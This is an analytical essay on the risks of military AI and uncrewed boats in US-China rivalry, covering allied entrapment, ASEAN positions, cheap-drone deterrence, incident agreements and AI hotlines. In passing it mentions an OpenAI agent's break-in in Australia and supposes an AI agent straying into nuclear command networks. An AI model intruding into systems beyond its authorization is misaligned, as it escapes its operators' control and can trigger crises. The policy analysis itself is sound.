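Allies that buy autonomous craft can also start a crisis without a decision by Washington. Suppose an American-built Philippine uncrewed boat is guarding a supply run to Second Thomas Shoal, where Manila keeps a few marines on a grounded warship. Officers ashore have set its software to fire on any craft that ignores a warning and comes within 200 metres of the supply boat. An American drone sends Manila the position of a Chinese uncrewed boat. An hour later, the Chinese boat ignores a warning and comes within that distance, and the Philippine boat sinks it without hurting anyone.

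China raised the risk by sending a boat so close, but the Philippines was the first to destroy something. The escalation was deliberate if Manila chose the 200-metre rule to sink an intruder, inadvertent if officers expected the rule only to scare Chinese boats away, and accidental if the software misjudged the distance. Manila would be responsible under international law in all three cases, because a state answers for what its armed forces do, including through their machines. It could claim self-defence, but coming close to a supply boat may not count as an attack.

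Washington has no duty to fight at this point, because nobody has attacked the Philippines. Now suppose a Chinese warship sinks the Philippine boat in return. The mutual defence treaty covers armed attacks on "public vessels", and its text does not require a crew. Manila could therefore invoke it over a machine. The treaties and laws that bind Washington differ surprisingly on this point:

| Partner | What the US commitment covers | Chinese attack on its uncrewed boat in international waters |
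|---|---|---|
| Philippines | Territory, armed forces, public vessels and aircraft in the Pacific | Apparently covered |
| Australia | Much the same | Apparently covered |
| Japan | Attacks in territory under Japanese administration | Probably not covered |
| South Korea | Attacks in territory under its administrative control | Probably not covered |
| Taiwan | No promise to fight; the president must inform Congress of threats | Not covered |

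Even if a treaty covers the boat, war would not be automatic. Washington could respond with a protest, more escorts or sanctions. Marcos said in 2024 that the deliberate killing of a Filipino would come very close to an act of war, but nobody has died in this example. Trump also decided not to bomb Iran over a lost drone in 2019. Manila and Washington would therefore probably treat the exchange as serious but well short of war.

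Beijing might see it differently, since the United States supplied both the boat and the information. Washington could reduce this danger by selling boats that need human approval to fire, or by insisting on a say in how allies set them. But the more control Washington has over the settings, the more reasonably China can blame it for a sinking. If it has none, officers in another country can pull it into a crisis. Allied governments should settle who controls the settings before delivery, because that will be harder to do after a boat has fired under the 200-metre rule.

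### States that refuse to choose

Most Southeast Asian countries do not want to join either side. Lee Hsien Loong, then Singapore's prime minister, wrote in 2020 that Asian countries did not want to have to choose between the United States and China. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the region's main organisation, works by consensus, and its members include both the Philippines, a US ally, and Cambodia, a close partner of China.

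ASEAN's defence ministers met in Penang, Malaysia, in February 2025 and adopted a joint statement on AI in defence. They recognised the technology's benefits and dangers and promised to share knowledge and good practice on responsible use, but they did not limit any weapon or create a way to check what members were doing. The statement probably went as far as all ten governments would accept, given how differently they approach the subject.

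Singapore has the most developed policy. Its defence ministry has said since 2021 that military AI should be responsible, safe, reliable and robust. Its navy began patrolling the Singapore Strait with uncrewed boats in 2025. Singapore is not a formal US ally, but it lets US warships and patrol aircraft use its bases. It also trains with China's forces. In 2023 it endorsed an American-led declaration on responsible military AI, but Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam did not.

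All four countries belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, which has called since 2018 for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Indonesia, which often speaks for the movement at the United Nations, has bought Chinese CH-4 drones and ordered Turkish ones, so neither great power controls its supply. Malaysia hosted the Penang meeting and prefers to deal quietly with Chinese coast guard patrols near its gas fields. Vietnam has the firmest policy, the "four nos" it set out in 2019, which rule out alliances, foreign bases, siding with one country against another, and using or threatening force.

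These policies can keep governents from being formally drawn into a conflict, but their location still exposes them to it. In December 2020 an Indonesian fisherman near Selayar, in the middle of the archipelago, caught an underwater glider that analysts thought was Chinese but that nobody claimed. Submarines pass between the Pacific and Indian oceans through Indonesian straits, so both sides would want to monitor those straits in a war. Even if Indonesia declared itself neutral, it could still find their underwater drones in its waters, and it might not know whose they were.

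### Shipping, chips and the price of someone else's crisis

Trade exposes countries in the region to a conflict even if the fighting never reaches them. CSIS has estimated that goods worth about $2.45 trillion, more than a fifth of the world's maritime trade, passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2022. Japan and South Korea each received nearly a third of their imports through the strait. Ships could sail east of Taiwan instead, using modestly more time and fuel, but a wider war in the South China Sea would be harder to avoid.

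A standoff can be expensive even if neither side fires a shot. During the attacks on Red Sea shipping in early 2024, insurers charged up to about 1% of a ship's value for a single voyage. At that rate, the owner of a $100 million ship would pay $1 million each time it entered the danger area. Malaysian exporters and Vietnamese factories would bear some of the cost of the pressure Beijing and Washington put on each other.

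Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cut world output by about 10% in its first year, and a blockade by about 5%. In a war, the United States would lose 6.7% of its output, Japan 13.5% and South Korea about 23%. Such estimates depend heavily on their assumptions, but the differences between countries are large and support the earlier guess that an ally could lose about three times as much as its patron in a disaster.

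Much of the damage would come from disruption to the chip trade. Malaysia does about 13% of the world's chip testing and packaging, and Singapore makes roughly a tenth of all chips. Both depend on supply chains that run through Taiwan. They also suffer when the United States and China use the chip trade against each other in peacetime. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the strains on relations after Shenzhen. In July 2025, Malaysia began to require permits for exports of advanced American AI chips because Washington suspected that some were reaching China.

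Taiwan could lose leverage with Washington if chip production moves to the United States. Trump said on 2 July 2026 that Taiwan had taken almost all of America's chip business and that he wanted the United States to have nearly 60% of chip capacity by the end of his term, according to *台媒：谷立言与特朗普立场渐行渐远* (2026), a Global Times commentary. The commentary concludes that Washington will value Taiwan less once the United States has the factories. It is clearly meant to discourage Taiwanese readers, but its reasoning has some merit, because Taiwan's chips make Washington willing to take more risk to defend the island. The target is very ambitious, though, so this leverage will not disappear soon.

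### Can smaller states shape the rules?

Researchers at Malaysia's National Defence University think ASEAN could do more than absorb the effects of the rivalry. In *Emerging Military Technologies in the U.S.–China Rivalry*, Aman, Roslam and Krishnan (2026) analysed defence strategies, official statements and policy reports from 2019 to 2025. They found that most ASEAN members have limited choices because they lack technical capacity, have weak cybersecurity and equipment that does not work well together, and rely on foreign suppliers. They still argue that ASEAN could become a "proactive stabilising actor" by writing regional standards for military AI and agreeing on measures to prevent misunderstandings.

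ASEAN's defence ministers set some precedent in 2018 when they adopted the first multilateral guidelines for encounters between military aircraft. Southeast Asian governments can also set conditions on access to their ports, airfields and airspace. Singapore, for example, could require any uncrewed vessel that docks there to broadcast its identity and have an operator who answers the radio. Because so many foreign ships use the port, such a rule could spread without a treaty.

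ASEAN's record on harder subjects is poor. ASEAN and China promised a code of conduct for the South China Sea in 2002 and took until 2023 to set a deadline of 2026 for finishing it. ASEAN's 1995 treaty banning nuclear weapons from the region invited the five recognised nuclear powers to sign a protocol respecting it, and thirty years later none had. Aman and colleagues' conclusion also fits badly with the theory they use, structural realism, which holds that states compete for security because no authority stands above them and that weak states mostly have to adapt. Their documents are good evidence of the constraints, but official statements cannot show whether ASEAN could make Washington or Beijing change a weapon.

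The optimistic view therefore seems only partly right. Small states can probably influence how uncrewed craft identify themselves and keep their distance, because both great powers gain from avoiding pointless collisions. But they have little chance of stopping either power from building weapons it thinks it needs for a war over Taiwan.

### Deterrence with cheap drones

Smaller states might gain more from buying weapons than from writing rules. Ukraine, with hardly any navy, used missiles and explosive boats to drive Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea and reopen its grain exports. If Taiwan or Vietnam could do the same to an attacker, it could rely less on the threat of a wider war. This approach, called deterrence by denial, works even if a patron hesitates, so it should ease fears of abandonment. It should also ease fears of entrapment, because an ally that can hold out for a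 few weeks does not need Washington to threaten major escalation on the first day.

Explosive boats look inexpensive compared with the ships they could disable. Suppose each boat costs $250,000 and has a 5% chance of reaching and disabling a landing ship. Fifty boats would cost $12.5 million and have about a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The ship would cost many times more, even without counting the troops aboard. But if jamming and gunfire reduced each boat's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one success would fall to about 39%. The argument for the boats depends mostly on each boat's chance of success, which nobody has measured against China's navy.

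Taiwan also makes too few drones. It made only about 10,000 in 2024, according to the Taiwanese think tank DSET, and its government hopes to make 180,000 a year by 2028. Taiwan's military drones are more expensive because Taipei does not want Chinese parts in them, and China dominates the market for cheap motors and batteries. China can also build explosive boats, and far more of them than Taiwan can.

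Denial is least useful against the pressure that China actually applies. A drone swarm can sink landing ships, but it cannot stop a coast guard patrol off Taiwan's east coast unless Taipei is willing to attack first. A Vietnamese or Philippine commander would face the same problem with a Chinese ship that only blocks the way. Cheap drones could therefore make an invasion less likely but leave blockades, inspections and ramming as Beijing's more promising options. In those situations, the two sides would still be testing each other's willingness to take risks, and a small state would still want to know what Washington would do.

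## Agreements to limit the risk

Washington and Beijing could make these tests of will less dangerous by agreeing on rules beforehand. Rivals have done this in two different ways, and the United States and the Soviet Union used both in the same week in May 1972.

On 26 May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed agreements that restricted defences against nuclear missiles and froze the number of long-range missile launchers. These were arms control agreements, which limit weapons in ways each side can check. Each country's satellites could count the other's missile silos. A day earlier, the US Navy secretary and the commander of the Soviet navy had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which did not reduce either fleet. It was a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. Other examples are hotlines and advance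 notice of exercises.

### What the two navies agreed in 1972

American and Soviet crews had spent years harassing each other. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American carrier.

Under the agreement, captains had to keep clear of each other's formations and use agreed signals. They could no longer aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge, as an American aircraft had done to the submarine B-59 in 1962. The navies also promised to give several days' notice of dangerous exercises, to exchange reports of incidents through their attachés and to meet every year.

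The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones reported in 1985 that serious incidents had fallen from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the year to June 1983. Better relations in the 1970s may explain part of the fall, but the navies kept meeting after relations worsened again. The rules were also easy to check, because a captain could see whether the other ship was pointing its guns at him and could photograph it for the next meeting.

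### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have copied much of this in their own confidence-building measures. They set up talks on maritime safety in 1998, opened a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008, and agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015. At the latest maritime talks, in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, they reviewed how they had carried out those rules over the past year, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The rules apply only to the two countries' armed forces, so they don't cover a Chinese coast guard ship ramming a Philippine boat.

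The telephone link has often failed when Washington most wanted it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University blames the Chinese chain of command. In a passage quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), she writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. If she is right, a faster telephone link would help very little, because Chinese officials would still wait for their leaders to decide before answering.

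Beijing has also cancelled talks to show anger. It suspended the maritime talks after Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and agreed to resume them only when Biden and Xi met in November 2023. A year later, according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024), China's defence minister declined to meet Austin. Similarly, US Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld cut back military contacts after the 2001 collision near Hainan.

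The older hotline between Washington and Moscow worked better. The two governments set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, as a teleprinter link for written messages. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. Within hours, while his government was still working out what had happened, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were heading to the area to investigate. He wanted to keep Soviet leaders from thinking the United States was joining the war.

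The American and Chinese militaries are trying to improve how they communicate in a crisis. They met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 and discussed additional channels and quicker ways to reach each other, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), gives the aim as avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation" and calls this the working group's fourth meeting.

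In September the two militaries had also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). It still appeared unsigned in early December. The Russian magazine Profile's *США и Китай готовят меморандум* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, attributes the slow progress to disagreements inside the US administration, so Beijing may not be the main obstacle this time.

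### What Biden, Trump and Xi agreed about AI

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement comes closest to arms control because it rules out handing that decision to AI, but neither government can check whether the other is complying. It also covers only the decision, not the warnings and advice that lead up to it. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that the statement was an important point of agreement, even though both countries showed signs of building AI more deeply into their nuclear and related systems.

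The next step came in September 2026, around Xi's visit to the White House. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, recounts that American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency". Each government then published its own version of what they had agreed. The American one is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two side by side:

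| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the new channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Most of the difference comes from Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text does not use it.

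The wording could still cause disputes, because "superintelligence" usually means something much narrower than "AI". If an American patrol boat's software misread a Chinese manoeuvre, Beijing could call that an AI incident, while an American official who wanted to keep it secret could argue that it had nothing to do with superintelligence. Berkowitz also notes that neither side has made clear which incidents would count or what notice it would give.

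Lonergan argues that these terms should be judged as confidence-building measures. They would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance of AI power, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. She thinks both governments face the same trade-off. They want the military advantages of AI, and Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", but they also worry about how it could affect decisions about nuclear weapons. That makes modest steps more realistic than limits. China also worries about how AI could affect Communist Party rule, so the two governments may have different dangers in mind when they discuss its risks.

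It also matters who would answer a call. The first session of the AI dialogue took place in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), and Bessent has led the American effort. Trade officials might handle a case like the OpenAI agent's break-in in Australia well, since it involved a company's software, but they would be the wrong people to call about two armed boats near Sabina Shoal. China's foreign ministry has one department that handles both AI and arms control, while in the United States several agencies share that work.

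### What happened in Shenzhen

A week before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

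On 19 November Trump and Xi agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The official Chinese account, reported by Xinhua, is vaguer and does not mention guardrails. In it, Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that people always control it. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

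It is unclear whether the AI dialogue due in November took place. Neither account of the summit describes a session, a list of incidents to report or a working channel. Trump and Xi may return to the subject in December, when they are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Votes at the United Nations and signatures in Spain

International talks have put even less pressure on the two countries. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, but they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and its votes make each country's position clearer. Governments have also held three summits on responsible military AI that ended in voluntary declarations.

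| Date | Vote or declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| December 2023 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | For | Abstained |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for action, Seoul | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Against | Abstained |
| February 2026 | Declaration, A Coruña, Spain | Did not sign | Did not sign |

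Only 35 of the 85 governments at A Coruña signed the text. The biggest change is that the Trump administration no longer supports the kind of text that the Biden administration did. China has been more reluctant throughout to support such agreements, although it has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on some autonomous weapons.

Beijing's support for a ban on autonomous weapons commits it to little, because it defines the weapons it would ban very narrowly. Among other things, a banned weapon would have to be impossible to stop once started and able to expand its own abilities as it learned. The ban would not cover an armed boat that chose its own targets but had a working stop command. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each attack. Both governments can therefore speak in favor of human control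 while building weapons that fire unless a person stops them.

Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, accepts that a global convention on military AI is unrealistic for now. In a Beijing lecture, he suggested a pause before crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and hoped that Washington and Beijing would discuss the idea (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel, said at the same event that the two countries should lead the rule-making rather than wait for Europe.

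### Rules for uncrewed craft

In a 2021 paper, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave near other countries' forces. They also suggested marking such craft and keeping them out of some areas.

In the earlier example of two patrol boats near Sabina Shoal, rules like these could have stopped the trouble at several points. An agreement could require every uncrewed boat to broadcast its identity and to answer a warning with a standard reply that includes its supervisor's radio channel, so that nobody would mistake silence for a refusal. It could also ban jamming at close range and require a boat that loses its link to stop or turn away from the nearest ship, which would have kept the American boat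 from speeding towards the Chinese cutter.

Each side could judge the other's compliance from its boats' movements, so neither would have to reveal its software. A single violation might be a malfunction, but if Chinese boats kept cutting across American ones after several complaints, Washington could reasonably conclude that Beijing wanted them to. Checking whether a boat needs human permission to fire would be much harder, because a boat that needs permission may behave the same as one that doesn't until it fires.

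### Red lines and an AI hotline

Melanie Sisson of Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai made broader proposals in September 2026 in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both took part in a dialogue on AI and security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Neither government has publicly endorsed their proposals, according to AsiaOne.

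Sisson would allow only humans to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would ban AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would add protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. He fears that one country's defensive software could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understands what happened.

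| Proposal | Failure it would prevent | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for uncrewed craft (Horowitz) | Two machines misread each other's movements | Watch how the craft behave |
| No AI decision to use nuclear weapons (Jiang) | A false alarm leads to a launch that nobody ordered | Almost impossible from outside |
| Human approval for cyberattacks on nuclear command systems (Sisson) | A stray AI agent looks like preparation for war | Find the intrusion, but probably not who approved it |
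| Shared definition of human control (Jiang) | Two governments use the same words for different practices | Compare published rules, though real practice may differ |
| Military hotline for AI incidents (Jiang) | An accident looks like an attack | Make test calls and see who answers |
| Pause at technical thresholds (Geiss) | Developers build dangerous systems in a rush | Inspect data centres, which neither side now allows |

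Sisson's rule would be easier to check if it banned all intrusions into nuclear command networks, including those a person had approved. China might detect American software in its network, but it could not tell whether a person had approved the intrusion. Under a full ban, finding the software would be enough to establish a violation, although China would still have to work out who sent it. But a full ban would require both countries to stop spying on each other's nuclear command systems, which they would probably refuse to do. Some military networks may also carry both nuclear and conventional orders, and each side would want to disrupt the conventional orders early in a war.

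A hotline call does not prove that an attack was accidental, because a government that attacked on purpose could also call to say it was an accident. Suppose Beijing finds an American AI agent in one of its military networks and thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington sent it deliberately. If Washington would call to deny this after 90% of real accidents and 60% of deliberate attacks, a call should lower Beijing's estimate only to 40%.

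The call would be more convincing if it had to include something an attacker would not want to give away, such as the agent's activity records and a way to shut it down. If Washington would provide these after 90% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks, Beijing's estimate of the chance that the incident was deliberate would fall to 10%. The two governments should therefore agree in advance on what a report has to contain. Neither the American nor the Chinese text of September 2026 specifies this.

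### Would a state that uses risk want less of it?

The main objection to all these measures is that a state may not want to remove a danger that works in its favour. If China wants American ships and aircraft to stay away, it benefits from their crews' fear of a collision, and rules that made close encounters safe would weaken that fear.

American officials have reported that their Chinese counterparts compare safety measures to giving a speeding driver a seat belt, because they think the measures would encourage the United States to send more patrols. On 3 June 2023 a Chinese warship cut across the path of the American destroyer USS Chung-Hoon in the Taiwan Strait, passing within about 140 metres. The next day Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, told a conference in Singapore that the way to avoid such incidents was for foreign ships and aircraft not to come near China.

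That comparison is self-serving but not foolish. In the earlier illustration, ten clashes between uncrewed craft, each with a 4% chance of leading to serious fighting, gave a total risk of about 34%. If new rules halved the risk of each clash to 2%, the total would fall to about 18%. But if both governments then felt safe enough to send more craft, and the number of clashes rose to 21, the total would return to almost 35%.

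The United States also uses risk, because its strategic ambiguity over Taiwan depends partly on Beijing not knowing how far a crisis might go. Washington therefore has its own reasons to refuse rules that would make its forces more predictable.

The best reply is that even a state that uses risk to pressure a rival wants to control how much risk there is. Faulty software adds little to a threat if the danger continues after the rival concedes, as it would with an automated launch system left running. The state that built the software also faces that danger, so it can take less risk on purpose. Suppose Beijing will accept a total risk of disaster of 14% in a crisis. If faulty software creates a 5% risk, Beijing can deliberately add a separate risk of only about 9.5%. If an agreement cut the software risk to 1%, Beijing could add about 13%.

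This gives Beijing a selfish reason to sign, but it means the agreement might not make the crisis any safer. If Chinese leaders used all the extra room, the total risk would still be 14%. They might not use it, since governments often stop well short of the most risk they could bear, and China has usually kept its exercises around Taiwan within careful limits. Even if they did, the danger would at least come from choices that leaders could reverse.

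The Soviet Union behaved similarly. In February 1988, almost 16 years after the Incidents at Sea Agreement, two American warships sailed through waters in the Black Sea that Moscow claimed. Two Soviet ships deliberately bumped them, after one of the Soviet ships warned the Americans by radio that it had orders to strike them if necessary. The collisions caused some damage but no deaths, and in 1989 the two governments agreed on how to interpret the rules for passing through each other's waters. Moscow used the risk of a clash to press its claim, but it also made sure the Americans understood what was happening.

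China's behaviour in November 2026 fits both the objection and the reply. On 2 November, American and Chinese officers began talks on crisis communication in Washington, and China made more flights around Taiwan than on any other day that year. Beijing seemed to see no contradiction in raising the pressure while discussing how to keep it from escalating.

Negotiators should probably begin with rules that a state can accept without giving up deliberate pressure. Beijing could keep shadowing American ships and still agree that a boat with a broken radio link must stop, or that an officer may report an AI accident before the leadership has met. Freeman's account of the Chinese system suggests that the reporting rule would be much harder to get, because Xi would have to let a fairly junior officer speak to the Americans without first asking permission.
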